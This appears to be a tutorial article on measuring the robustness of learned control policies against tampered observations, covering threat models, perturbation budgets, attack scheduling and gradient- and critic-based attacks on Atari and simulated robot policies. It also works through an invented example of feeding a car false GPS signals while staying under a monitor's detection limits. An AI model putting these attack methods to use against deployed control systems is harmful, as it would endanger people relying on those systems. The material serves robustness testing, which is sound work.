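# How to measure whether a learned control policy withstands tampering with its observations

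## Learned control policies and the inputs an attacker can alter

A learned control policy is a trained function, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions over many steps. Such policies play video games, steer simulated robots and, in some projects, drive cars. Most are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the policy receives numerical rewards for its actions and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that later actions receive higher rewards. When the function is a deep neural network, researchers call this deep reinforcement learning.

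A policy has access to the world only through its observations. An attacker who can alter these observations, by editing a camera feed or falsifying a position signal, can make a good policy act badly without changing the world or the policy's network. How badly it acts depends on what the attacker can alter, and a tester's measurement also depends on how thoroughly the tester searches for the worst alteration.

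A neural network driving a car might choose between two actions, braking and driving on. The true state is the actual situation at a given step, including the car's speed and a pedestrian's position. The observation is the data that reaches the network, here a camera frame. The two differ even without an attacker, since a frame leaves out whatever is behind a parked van. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), treats such partial observation as the general case.

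The reward is one number per step. Suppose the car receives 1 for each step it drives along a clear road, 0 for each step it brakes, and −100 for hitting a pedestrian, which ends the episode (one run of the task). The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. In long tasks, a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. At γ = 0.99, driving forever along a clear road gives a discounted return of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The value of a state is the expected discounted return from that state onwards. Testers compare the average return without an attack (the clean return) with the average return under a stated attack (the attacked return).

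### The decision process, with and without an attacker

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In this model the policy receives s itself, and some deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state, is the best available in every state.

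In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) placed an attacker between the state and the policy. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process adds a sixth part to the usual five, the perturbation set B(s), which contains every observation the attacker may show when the true state is s. At each step, the attacker, a function ν, chooses an observation ν(s) from B(s). The policy then draws an action a from π(a | ν(s)), the probabilities it assigns to actions given that observation. The next state s′ still depends on the true state, according to p(s′ | s, a). If a pedestrian is ahead and the attacker shows the car a frame on which the network outputs "drive on", the car drives towards the pedestrian.

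B(s) limits the attacker, and without some limit the problem can become trivial. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues let B(s) contain all observations in which every number is within a budget ε of its true value (an L-infinity ball of radius ε). *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) uses the same ball and cites six earlier works that did so. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the transition rule almost unchanged, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) also studies perturbed state observations.

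The 2020 analysis assumes that ν depends only on the current state and stays the same over time. Under that assumption, the worst-case value V of a fixed policy satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

In each state, the strongest attacker picks the permitted observation ŝ whose resulting actions give the lowest sum of immediate reward and discounted future worst-case value, V. Because the sum includes future value, this attacker may pass up a small harm now to cause a larger one later. In a problem with a handful of states, testers can compute V by updating it repeatedly until it stops changing. For a network that reads images, finding the exact minimum is infeasible, so testers approximate it with gradient attacks or a trained attacker policy. A weak approximation makes the tested policy look more robust than it is.

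When an attacker can alter observations, there may be no policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues prove this with an example that has three states in a ring and two actions, stay and move on. Moving on from the first state earns a reward of 1, as does staying in the second or third, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Without an attack, the best policy has a value of 100 in every state. Suppose the attacker can show any state as any other, and shows the second state when the true state is the first, and the first state otherwise. That policy then takes the wrong action every time, and its value falls to 0. A policy that ignores its observations and chooses each action with equal probability has a value of 50 with or without the attack. One that always stays has a value of 0 in the first state and 100 in the other two. No policy is best in all three states under attack, so which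 policy counts as the most robust can depend on where episodes start. The random policy also shows why the drop in value under attack is a poor measure by itself, since its value doesn't drop but is only half of what the best policy achieves without an attack.

### Adversarial examples in classification and in control

The idea of small, harmful alterations came from image classification. An adversarial example is an input A = C + δ, where a classifier labels C correctly, δ is too small for a person to notice, and the classifier labels A wrongly. Behzadan and Munir (2017) explain in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* that networks misclassify adversarial examples far more often than inputs with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than δ. Withstanding random sensor noise is therefore a much easier test for a policy than withstanding an attacker.

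A policy's errors can differ greatly in their consequences, whereas a classifier treats each input separately and the harm is a wrong label. As Schott and colleagues point out, an altered observation affects the rest of an episode only if it changes the decision at that step, so many alterations have no effect. When the decision does change, the loss depends on the situation the policy is in. Suppose an attacker paints a pedestrian onto one frame of a clear road. The car brakes for a step, and its value from there is 99 instead of 100. If the attacker instead erases the only real pedestrian from one frame, the car drives on, which has a value of −100. Braking would have had a value of 99 (no reward for that step, then the clear road). A count of wrong decisions would score each attack as one, although the losses are 1 and 199.

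Errors also compound, because each action affects the next true state and therefore all later observations. A car that starts braking a second late may reach a position where no action can prevent a collision, even if the attacker stops tampering. Researchers therefore report lost return as the main result and the number of changed actions as a secondary figure.

### Attacks on other parts of the system

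*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attacker: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. If an attacker alters the actions of a self-driving car, the policy outputs "brake" but the command is changed before it reaches the wheels. If the dynamics are altered, the observations are still accurate, but the brakes are worn or the road is icy. A robust Markov decision process models this case by giving the policy the true state and assuming the worst transition probabilities within a set. An opponent who cuts in front of the car also belongs in this category because that driver changes the true state, although the driver's behaviour can also produce misleading observations.

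Altered rewards and altered training data harm the policy while it is still learning. Behzadan and Munir, for example, perturbed the Pong frames that a network received during training to try to make it learn a strategy chosen by the attacker.

The word "robust" covers all of these, but results for one do not carry over to another without separate evidence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) warn about the shared name in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. The confusion has also affected experiments. The same group notes that some early work trained policies on perturbed observations and then tested them mainly against changes in mass or friction. Ordinary sensor error, however, fits the state-adversarial model, which applies whether a person or a faulty receiver caused the shift. The 2020 paper opens with a car that hits a wall because its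 GPS position is slightly off.

### The first demonstration on trained policies

Huang, Papernot and colleagues published the first attack on policies that had already finished training in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), a few weeks after Behzadan and Munir's paper of January 2017. They trained policies with three algorithms on each of four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the return of each available action and choose the action with the highest estimate. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Each policy's input was the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, which makes 28,224 numbers per observation.

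The attack was a one-step gradient method, which takes little compute and shifts the input to make the policy's preferred action less likely. At a budget of ε = 0.001 per pixel, it cut the average return by half or more in many cases. The 256 grey levels of an 8-bit image are roughly 0.004 apart, so saving the altered frame as an ordinary 8-bit image rounds the change away. The result is good evidence that the networks are extremely sensitive, but weaker evidence of a practical threat, because an attacker who could edit only 8-bit frames could not have delivered this change. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used a ten-step gradient attack with a budget of one grey level, which an 8-bit frame can store. It reduced a DQN policy's return on Pong from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum, and another's return on Freeway from 34 to 0.

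Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the same total change in a few pixels. At ε = 0.001 the total is about 28, enough to turn about 28 of the 28,224 values from black to white. These concentrated changes reduced return the most. In one Pong frame, the perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy lost the point. Such a change is small when measured by a norm, but it alters the game state shown in the frame.

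DQN policies were more susceptible than the others, especially to changes spread over the whole frame in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Huang and colleagues also tested whether perturbations computed on one policy worked on another, trained either with the same algorithm from different random starting weights or with a different algorithm. Transferred attacks were weaker, particularly between algorithms, but in most games even attacks transferred between algorithms significantly lowered the return, especially at larger budgets. When the attack changed only a few pixels, transfer worked nearly as well as full access to the target for most games and algorithms. Keeping a network's parameters secret therefore gives little protection if the attacker can train a similar policy. The comparison between algorithms deserves more caution because it rests on at most three policies per game and algorithm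 (sometimes one), ten episodes for each average, and an attack that is weak by present standards.

### A fragile network and a fragile strategy

Zhang and colleagues (2021) separate two sources of weakness in a learned policy, only one of which lies in the neural network. A network playing Pong, for example, has to extract the ball's position and speed from the pixels, and imperceptible noise can make it extract the wrong ones.

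A theorem in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) helps explain how a network that is vulnerable to altered observations can still perform well on clean ones. Value-based methods such as DQN learn to approximate the optimal return of each action in each state. Li and colleagues construct a decision process in which the average error of that approximation over states can be arbitrarily small, and it leads to the wrong action in only a tiny share of states, yet almost every state is within distance ε of one of these bad states. Clean episodes rarely reach the bad states, but an attacker can alter the observation to match one at nearly every step. If the largest error is small, and not just the average, the vulnerable share of states in this construction shrinks to roughly the size of the perturbation.

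The other source is the strategy. The 2021 paper isolates it in a gridworld, a small board on which the policy moves from cell to cell. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and each encounter with a trap gives −1. The policy is a table of the best move for every cell, which the researchers computed exactly without a network. Without an attack, it goes straight to the target. The attacker can report the policy's position as any one of the four adjacent cells. The table then returns the right move for the reported cell, which can be the wrong move for the true one. Under the strongest attacker, the policy repeatedly runs into a trap and never reaches the target. Zhang and colleagues give its return as minus infinity, which is correct for the undiscounted sum of rewards, but with their discount factor of 0.9 the total could not fall below −10.

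Memory can fix this, but a better network cannot, because the table has no approximation error to remove. Once the attacker's behaviour is fixed, the policy faces an ordinary problem of partial observation, in which past observations and moves carry information about the true position. Zhang and colleagues gave that problem to a standard solver, which produced a controller with eight internal memory states that earned close to the full reward. The solver built the controller against this one known attacker, so the result does not show how it would fare against an attacker who adapts to it.

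Researchers disagree about how much the second weakness matters outside a toy gridworld. Li and colleagues assume that all the observations in B(s), the permitted perturbations of s, have the same best action as s. They prove that the ordinary optimal policy is then also the optimal robust one, which would leave the network's approximation errors as the only problem. They also argue that exceptions fill a very small part of the state space when ε is small and the task is complex. The gridworld violates the assumption because neighbouring cells have different best moves. Exceptions that fill little of the state space can still matter, because a car that stops for a pedestrian has to pass through the point where the best action switches from driving on to braking. The assumption is still plausible for imperceptible pixel noise. It fails once B(s) includes a frame from which the attacker has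 erased the pedestrian, because the best action for that frame is to drive on, and even a policy with no approximation errors would do so.

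## Stating what the attacker may do

The tester decides whether B(s) includes a frame without the pedestrian, and the same policy can look robust under one choice and vulnerable under the other. A threat model is the written record of such decisions: what the attacker can alter, by how much, how often, with what knowledge and to what end. Without one, a policy's return under attack is hard to interpret. Two teams could correctly report that the same policy keeps 90% and 10% of its clean return, because they assumed different attackers.

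### Which inputs the attacker reaches

An attacker rarely controls everything a policy observes. Someone with write access to a camera feed can change every pixel, while a printed patch changes only the pixels where it appears. Someone who transmits a false GPS signal can change the position reading but not the wheel-speed reading.

For simulated robots, whose policies read a list of joint angles and velocities, testers commonly let the attacker alter every number. This gives the attacker a lot of freedom, but the test is still easy if the attack uses that freedom badly. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) attacked a simulated four-wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without touching hazards. When they spread the perturbation evenly over all inputs, the robot strayed a little but still arrived. When they concentrated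 the same budget on the inputs that cover the robot's front, it ran into hazards and never reached the goal. This is one illustrative task, but it shows that spreading the perturbation evenly can make a policy look safer than it is.

If a policy reads several frames at once, the threat model should specify whether the attacker can alter a frame again after the policy has received it. Many Atari policies receive the last four frames, so each frame appears in four successive observations. An attacker who recomputes the whole perturbation at every step can alter the same frame in four different ways, but someone tampering with a live feed could alter each frame only once.

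### Norms and what they permit

A norm reduces a perturbation δ, a list of n changes, to one number. The L0 norm counts the inputs that change, which suits an attacker who controls a few sensors completely. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so all inputs share one budget. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, so each input has its own limit, as with sensors that each have a maximum error. An attacker can therefore change one input more by changing the others less under an L2 budget, but not under an L-infinity budget.

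According to Zhang, Duan and colleagues, researchers commonly use the L-infinity norm for images and often prefer the L2 norm for physical states. But the 2020 and 2021 papers by Zhang, Chen and colleagues both apply L-infinity budgets to simulated robots.

If k inputs change by at most ε each, the L2 size of the perturbation is at most ε√k, or ε√n when all n inputs can change. The table applies this formula to budgets for several tasks. Hopper is a one-legged robot, Ant is a four-legged robot and Reacher is a jointed arm, all in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The robot budgets come from Zhang and colleagues (2020) for Reacher and Zhang and colleagues (2021) for Hopper and Ant.

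| Input | Numbers in the observation | L-infinity budget | Largest L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 1.58 |
| Reacher | 11 | 1.5 | 4.97 |
| One 84 by 84 frame | 7,056 | 1/255 | 0.33 |
| One 84 by 84 frame | 7,056 | 15/255 | 4.94 |

Ant's ε is twice Hopper's, but the L2 change it permits is more than six times as large, so a larger ε does not reliably mean a harder test when the tasks differ. Converting everything to L2 doesn't solve the problem either. Reacher at 1.5 and the frame at 15/255 permit almost the same L2 change, but each Reacher input can move by up to 1.5 times its usual variation, while each pixel can move by at most 6% of the brightness range.

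On Ant, any perturbation that changes each input by at most 0.15 has an L2 size of at most 1.58. A policy that withstands all L2 perturbations up to 1.58 therefore also withstands the L-infinity attack. The converse does not hold, because an L2 limit of 1.58 lets the attacker put the entire change into one joint reading and shift it by more than ten times the L-infinity limit.

### What epsilon means in physical units

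Programmers usually rescale inputs before passing them to a network, and ε then applies to the rescaled numbers. For an image, a budget of 1/255 is one grey level if brightness runs from 0 to 1, but half a grey level if it runs from −1 to 1.

For robots, the unit of the attacker's budget depends on data. Zhang and colleagues (2020) rescaled states by their standard deviations. In one set of experiments, they measured these while running an undefended policy without an attack. A budget of ε then lets the attacker change input i by up to ε × σᵢ in physical units, where σᵢ is that input's standard deviation. If an input hardly varied during those runs, the attacker can barely change it, even if its sensor is inaccurate. If the tester recomputes σᵢ for each policy, a policy that moves more vigorously faces larger physical errors at the same ε. The tester should therefore fix the scaling before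 comparing policies and publish it with the budget.

Dividing by σᵢ turns a known sensor error into a budget. If the sensor for input i can be wrong by eᵢ, then εᵢ = eᵢ/σᵢ. Suppose a car's policy reads three numbers instead of a camera frame. These invented figures show what happens:

| Input | Standard deviation | Maximum sensor error | Budget after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest obstacle | 20 m | 1 m | 0.05 |
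| Speed | 4 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.05 |
| Sideways position, from GPS | 0.5 m | 1 m | 2 |

No single ε suits both the car's GPS and its obstacle reading. An ε of 0.05 would allow a GPS error of only 2.5 cm, a fortieth of the real error, while an ε of 2 would allow the obstacle reading to be wrong by 40 m. Setting a separate ε for each input solves this, and the definition of B(s) permits it.

Sensor error is the right basis for the budget when the claim is about faults, but for deliberate tampering the budget should follow from what the attacker can access. It is zero for inputs the attacker can't reach. For the others, the limit may be the largest change that a monitoring system lets through. An attacker who can replace a camera feed can change each pixel by more than 1/255, and would stay within that limit only to avoid notice.

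Many published budgets have neither basis. Zhang and colleagues (2021) set theirs much as the 2020 paper did, and Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, use values common in earlier work. Inheriting a budget makes results easier to compare, provided the budget is the same. The budget for Ant was 0.2 in the 2020 paper and 0.15 in the 2021 paper, so returns under attack are not directly comparable between the two. An inherited budget also gives no information about whether the policy would survive the errors of an actual robot.

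### How often, and at which steps

A per-step budget limits the size of each alteration but not how many the attacker makes. A threat model can add a limit for the whole episode, either on the number of steps at which the attacker alters the observation or, as in some certificates, on the total size of the changes.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote the first kind of limit as an optimisation problem. For each step t of an episode of length L, the attacker chooses a perturbation δₜ and a switch bₜ, which is 1 to attack and 0 to wait. The policy receives sₜ + bₜδₜ. The attacker minimises the expected return while the sum of the switches stays at or below a limit Γ. There are 2^L possible schedules, too many to search, so Lin and colleagues used a rule of thumb: attack when the policy strongly favours one action over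 another. They measured this preference as

c(s) = max over a of π(a | s) − min over a of π(a | s)

and attacked whenever c(s) reached a threshold β. For DQN policies, they first converted the estimated returns into probabilities with the softmax function, in which each action's probability is proportional to e raised to its estimated return.

For the car from the previous section, driving on is worth 100 on a clear road and braking is worth 99. The softmax gives probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, so c is 0.46. With a pedestrian ahead, braking is worth 99 and driving on −100, so c is almost 1. With β at 0.5, the attacker does nothing on the clear road and attacks when the pedestrian appears. The rule is less reliable for a policy that outputs probabilities directly. Such a policy may drive on with probability 0.99 whenever the road is clear, which makes c high at steps where a mistake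 does little harm.

Lin and colleagues tested the rule on five Atari games, with policies trained by DQN and A3C. At each chosen step, they searched for a perturbation that would make the policy take its lowest-ranked action without changing any pixel value by more than 0.007. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, compared schedules more directly, though only on Pong. Their A3C policy read frames of 42 by 42 pixels, and they attacked it using the one-step gradient method with ε = 0.001. Altering every tenth frame, about 125 times per episode, did little damage. They then altered a frame only when the policy's estimate of the state's value exceeded 1.4 on the unaltered image, reasoning that a high value in Pong means the policy is about to score. This schedule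 used about 120 alterations per episode and was far more effective.

Attacking only when the value exceeds a threshold would not suit every task. A self-driving car's value is almost the same on a clear road as when it is about to brake for a pedestrian, so the threshold would barely distinguish the two. An attacker needs to know how much harm a wrong action would do, which a high value does not measure. A tester who limits the number of altered steps should therefore let the attacker choose which steps to alter, and should try more than one way of choosing them.

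Kos and Song also tried computing a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reusing it on the next nine. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. An attack on "one frame in ten" can therefore be weak, if the attacker alters only those frames, or strong, if the attacker computes a new perturbation for those frames and reuses it on the rest. The result also suggests that an attacker with slow hardware could still do full damage to this policy.

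### Perturbations that change gradually

With only a per-step budget, an attacker can push a reading to its upper limit at one step and its lower limit at the next. Many physical causes can't do that. Liang and colleagues give the example of wind, which doesn't blow hard to the southeast at one moment and to the northwest at the next. They call a perturbation temporally coupled if it satisfies two limits:

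‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

Here pₜ is the perturbation at step t, and ε̄ limits how much it can change from one step to the next. Liang and colleagues mostly set ε̄ to ε/5, which is 0.03 when ε = 0.15. An attacker then needs five steps to go from no perturbation to the full budget, and ten to go from one extreme to the other. Two perturbations within the budget differ by at most 2ε, so ε̄ has no effect once it reaches 2ε.

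The extra limit only removes options, so the strongest coupled attack cannot be worse for the policy than the strongest uncoupled one. Yet Liang and colleagues found coupled attacks that did more damage. They trained attackers with different values of ε̄ against a policy trained with WocaR-PPO, an earlier defence against ordinary perturbations. The attack was effective at ε̄ = 0.02 and weakened as they loosened the limit. Since the looser limit still permitted the stronger attack, the training procedure must have failed to find it. Liang and colleagues suggest that having fewer options makes a good attack easier to find. They also argue that a walking robot finds it harder to balance against a steady push in one direction than against alternating pushes, and the WocaR-PPO robot tended to fall to one side.

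A temporal limit describes disturbances that can't change abruptly from one step to the next. It also gives testers another way to search for attacks within the ordinary budget, so if the coupled attack yields the lower return, that return also applies to the uncoupled threat model.

### Knowledge, purpose and concealment

Unlike a black-box attacker, a white-box attacker can read the policy's parameters and compute gradients. But black-box attackers can differ widely in how much access they have. The trained attacker of Zhang and colleagues (2021) needs no gradients from the policy, but it needs the true state at every step and many training episodes with the policy, including the reward from each step. Someone with a copy of a robot's software and a good simulator could get this access, while someone who sees the robot only in the street probably could not. An evaluation that calls an attacker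 "black-box" should therefore list what the attacker can observe and how many trial runs the attack may use.

A description of the attacker should state separately what access it has to the true state. In the usual robot simulations, the unaltered observation and the state are the same list of numbers. On a road, an attacker might know more than the policy, for example if an accomplice on the pavement sees a pedestrian before any camera does. An attacker can also know less than the policy, or learn the state too late to alter the current frame.

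The threat model should also state what the attacker knows about the defence. An attack that takes the defence into account is called adaptive. Testers normally assume the attacker knows the defence, even if the owner intends to keep it secret, because secrets leak and because the aim is to find the lowest return an attacker can cause under the threat model.

Most evaluations assume that the attacker wants to lower the return. Changing the policy's actions as much as possible is a different aim because, as Zhang, Duan and colleagues point out, the policy can sometimes earn nearly as much with different actions. In what Lin and colleagues call an enchanting attack, the attacker tries to bring the policy to a chosen state after H steps. Their attacker used a video-prediction model to estimate where different action sequences would lead, and searched for one that ended near the chosen state.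 It then altered the current frame so that the policy would take the first action in the sequence, and planned again from the state that followed.

For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the predictions less accurate. Lin and colleagues generated the targets by playing random actions from the starting point, so every target was reachable. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can steer a policy, but not that an attacker can bring about any disaster they choose. Success rate is the natural measure for this kind of attack, because the return could fail to reflect the harm at all, for example if a car drives safely and efficiently to the wrong address.

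Finally, the attacker may need to avoid detection. Lin and colleagues attacked fewer steps partly for this reason, but they did not report testing against a detector. A small norm is a common proxy for concealment, although an automatic check can detect a tiny change and a large one can look entirely normal. Some later threat models instead require altered observations to look realistic or to be consistent with earlier observations.

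### A threat model for one task

Suppose an attacker wants to push the three-input car out of its lane by transmitting a false GPS signal. A monitor on the car compares GPS with a separate lane camera, which the policy doesn't use, and switches GPS off if the two differ by more than 1.5 m or if the difference changes by more than 0.1 m in one step. With these invented figures, the threat model could read as follows.

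| Choice | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Sideways position only | The false signal does not affect the distance or speed sensors |
| Size | At most 1.5 m from the true position, or 3 after scaling | Beyond this, the monitor switches GPS off |
| Change per step | At most 0.1 m, or 0.2 after scaling | A faster change also triggers the monitor |
| Timing | Any steps the attacker chooses, with no limit per episode | The transmitter can run throughout the journey |
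| Knowledge | The policy's parameters, its training method and the monitor's limits | The attacker may have bought the same model of car |
| True state | Position, speed and distance to the nearest obstacle, at every step | An accomplice follows in another car |
| Purpose | Make the car leave its lane | The tester reports how often this happens, as well as the attacked return |
| Concealment | The monitor must not respond | Otherwise the false signal stops reaching the policy |

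The attacker changes only one input, so the change has the same size under the L2 and L-infinity norms. The attacker needs 15 steps to build up the full error. A test that allowed sudden jumps would include attacks this monitor would stop. A test limited to the ordinary GPS error of 1 m would miss a third of the attacker's range.

The table has a reasons column because testers often give a budget without justifying it. A reader who sees only "ε = 3" can't tell whether the test was severe or trivial. Another mistake is to test a defended policy with an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. If the defence only makes gradients uninformative, a standard gradient attack will fail even though harmful observations still exist. Liang and colleagues avoided this by training attackers from scratch against each finished policy. Testers also sometimes leave out how often the attacker acts or the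 rule for choosing which steps to attack. Kos and Song's two schedules show that even an exact count of attacked steps is not enough without the rule.

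## Attacking the policy, from random noise to a trained attacker

Once the threat model fixes the perturbation set B(s), the tester has to search it for the observations that lower the return most. Each attack gives only an upper limit on the worst-case return. If one attack lowers a policy's return to 3,000, the strongest permitted attacker can lower it at least that far. Testers should therefore run several attacks and keep the lowest result, starting with attacks that need little compute and may already expose a fragile policy, and finishing with attackers that take hours to train.

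Most of these attacks use gradients from the policy's network. People who test their own policy have access to the network. If the attacker in their threat model doesn't, a white-box attack gives a pessimistic estimate of what that attacker could do.

### Random noise and gradient attacks

Random noise is the test that takes the least computation, because it needs only ordinary runs of the policy. At every step, the tester adds a random number between −ε and ε to each input. This is a reasonable model of sensor error, but random draws rarely come close to the worst perturbation.

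Suppose a driving policy reads three numbers, s = (0.2, 0.1, 0.4), and multiplies them by the weights w = (1, −2, 0.5). The car drives on if the sum is positive and brakes if it is negative. The sum is 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.2, so the car drives on. To make it brake, an attacker lowers the first and third inputs and raises the second. If each input moves by ε, the sum falls by ε(1 + 2 + 0.5) = 3.5ε, and the decision flips once ε exceeds 0.2/3.5, or about 0.057. At ε = 0.06, the altered input is (0.14, 0.16, 0.34) and the sum is −0.01.

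Uniform random noise at ε = 0.06 flips this decision about once in 10,000 draws, because all three inputs have to move by almost the full ε, each in the right direction. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses harsher noise that moves every input by exactly ε in a random direction, which would flip the decision one time in eight. With many inputs, random directions mostly cancel out. If a policy summed all 28,224 numbers of a four-frame Atari observation with weights of equal size, the best choice of directions would move the sum 168 times as far as a typical random choice (the square root of 28,224).

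The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds the best signs directly when the network is linear. It is the one-step attack that Huang and colleagues used on Atari policies:

ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇J(s, a⁺))

Here a⁺ is the action the policy prefers in s, and J(s, a⁺) = −log π(a⁺ | s) is a loss that grows as that action becomes less likely. The gradient ∇J gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input, and the attack uses only the signs of these rates. On the three-number policy, FGSM produces the perturbation above. Under an L2 budget, the attacker would move along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε, and would need an ε above 0.087. Either version requires one forward and one backward pass through the network at each step.

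FGSM can miss harmful observations because it ignores curvature. It measures the slope at the true observation and assumes the slope stays the same all the way to the edge of the budget. A deep network's output can dip halfway there and recover before the edge, so a full-sized step can skip over the harmful observation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes K smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

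ŝₖ₊₁ = clip(ŝₖ + η · sign(∇J(ŝₖ, a⁺))), starting from ŝ₀ = s

The step size is η, and "clip" moves any input more than ε from its true value back to the edge of the budget. PGD takes K times as much computation as FGSM, and its strength depends on details that test reports often leave out. Zhang and colleagues (2020) typically set η to ε/K. With ten steps, an input then reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient has the same sign every time. If the sign reverses once, the input ends at 0.8ε. Sun and colleagues used 30 steps of ε/10 against defended policies, enough for an input to reach one edge and then cross to the other.

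FGSM and PGD both perturb the observation to make the policy's preferred action less likely, and a switch to any other action counts as a success. Making the car brake for one step on a clear road therefore counts, even though it lowers the value only from 100 to 99. Both attacks also need a policy that chooses from a list of actions, which a robot policy that outputs continuous joint torques doesn't do.

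### Choosing a harmful action

To cause more harm, an attacker needs an estimate of how bad each action is. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A network that estimates such values is called a critic, and many training algorithms produce one as a by-product. The critic-based attack, which Pattanaik and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses it to search for an observation that triggers a low-valued action:

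ŝₖ₊₁ = clip(ŝₖ − η · sign(∇Q(s, π(ŝₖ))))

The true state s has to stay in the first position, because the action takes effect in the true state. The 2018 version put the altered observation in both positions when computing the gradient. Zhang and colleagues corrected this and found that the attack did better.

A related error occurs in tests of policies trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for simulated robots. PPO trains a critic for states, V(s), but none for actions, so testers adapted the attack to minimise V(ŝ), the value of the state that the altered observation depicts. This is the wrong target, because the damage depends on how the policy acts in the true state. For example, if a pedestrian is ahead of a car, the true frame might have a value of 99, because the policy would brake, and a frame without the pedestrian a value of 100. An attack that minimises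 V(ŝ) would leave the pedestrian in the frame, even though removing the pedestrian would cause a collision. The failure of this attack against a PPO policy is therefore little evidence that the policy is robust.

Even with the right formula, the attack depends on how well the critic was trained, and a badly trained critic gives useless directions. The policy's owner may also not have kept the critic, since the policy doesn't need it after training.

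The maximal action difference attack does without a critic. It looks for the observation that changes the policy's action probabilities most, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Robot policies usually output the mean μ(s) of a bell-shaped distribution over torques, with a covariance matrix Σ that doesn't depend on the state. The attack then amounts to maximising

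(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))

over ŝ in B(s). Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the attack, had proved that the value a policy loses under attack is at most a constant times the largest change in its action probabilities. A perturbation that leaves those probabilities unchanged is therefore harmless. The reverse doesn't hold, since a large change of action can cost very little, and the attack cannot tell which changes do harm.

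It also fails if plain gradient steps start at ŝ = s, where the difference is zero, its lowest possible value, and the gradient is therefore zero too. If μ(s) = 3s for a single input, for example, the squared difference is 9(ŝ − s)² and its slope is 18(ŝ − s), which is zero at ŝ = s. The search never moves, and the tester records an attack that changed nothing. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding random noise to every step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Starting from a random point within the budget would also work. The attack takes about as much computation as PGD, roughly one gradient per step.

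If the threat model rules out access to the policy network, a tester can run this attack on an imitation of the policy. In the snooping attack of Inkawhich and colleagues, the attacker records the policy's states and actions, trains an imitation on them, and attacks the imitation. Zhang and colleagues (2021) recorded 100 episodes to train their imitation, then used the resulting perturbations against the real policy.

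Robust Sarsa, the other attack from the 2020 paper, trains a new critic for the finished policy. The tester runs the policy without an attack, collects transitions (state, action, reward, next state, next action) and trains a network Q to minimise

Σᵢ [rᵢ + γQ(sᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)]² + λ Σᵢ max over â near aᵢ of [Q(sᵢ, â) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)]²

The first sum is the usual training loss of Sarsa, a reinforcement learning method. It trains the critic to match each estimate to the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The second sum, weighted by λ, penalises jumps in the critic's estimate when the action changes slightly. Such jumps rarely reflect real differences in return, and their gradients would send the search in arbitrary directions. The tester then runs the critic-based attack with the new critic.

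The penalty can determine whether the attack works. On a pole-balancing task, Zhang and colleagues attacked a policy with a clean return of 1,000. A Sarsa critic trained without the penalty didn't lower the return, while one trained with it brought the return down to 92. But against an ordinary PPO policy controlling Humanoid, a simulated human figure, the critic without the penalty did more damage, bringing the return down to 716, compared with 1,036 for the critic with it. Testers should therefore try several values of λ, including zero. Zhang and colleagues trained 30 critics with different settings for each policy and reported the strongest, so this attack requires much more computation than the others so far. They also combined robust Sarsa with maximal action difference in one weighted objective. This hybrid brought the same Humanoid policy's return down to 884, lower than either maximal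 action difference or the penalised critic did alone.

### Why step-by-step attacks are short-sighted

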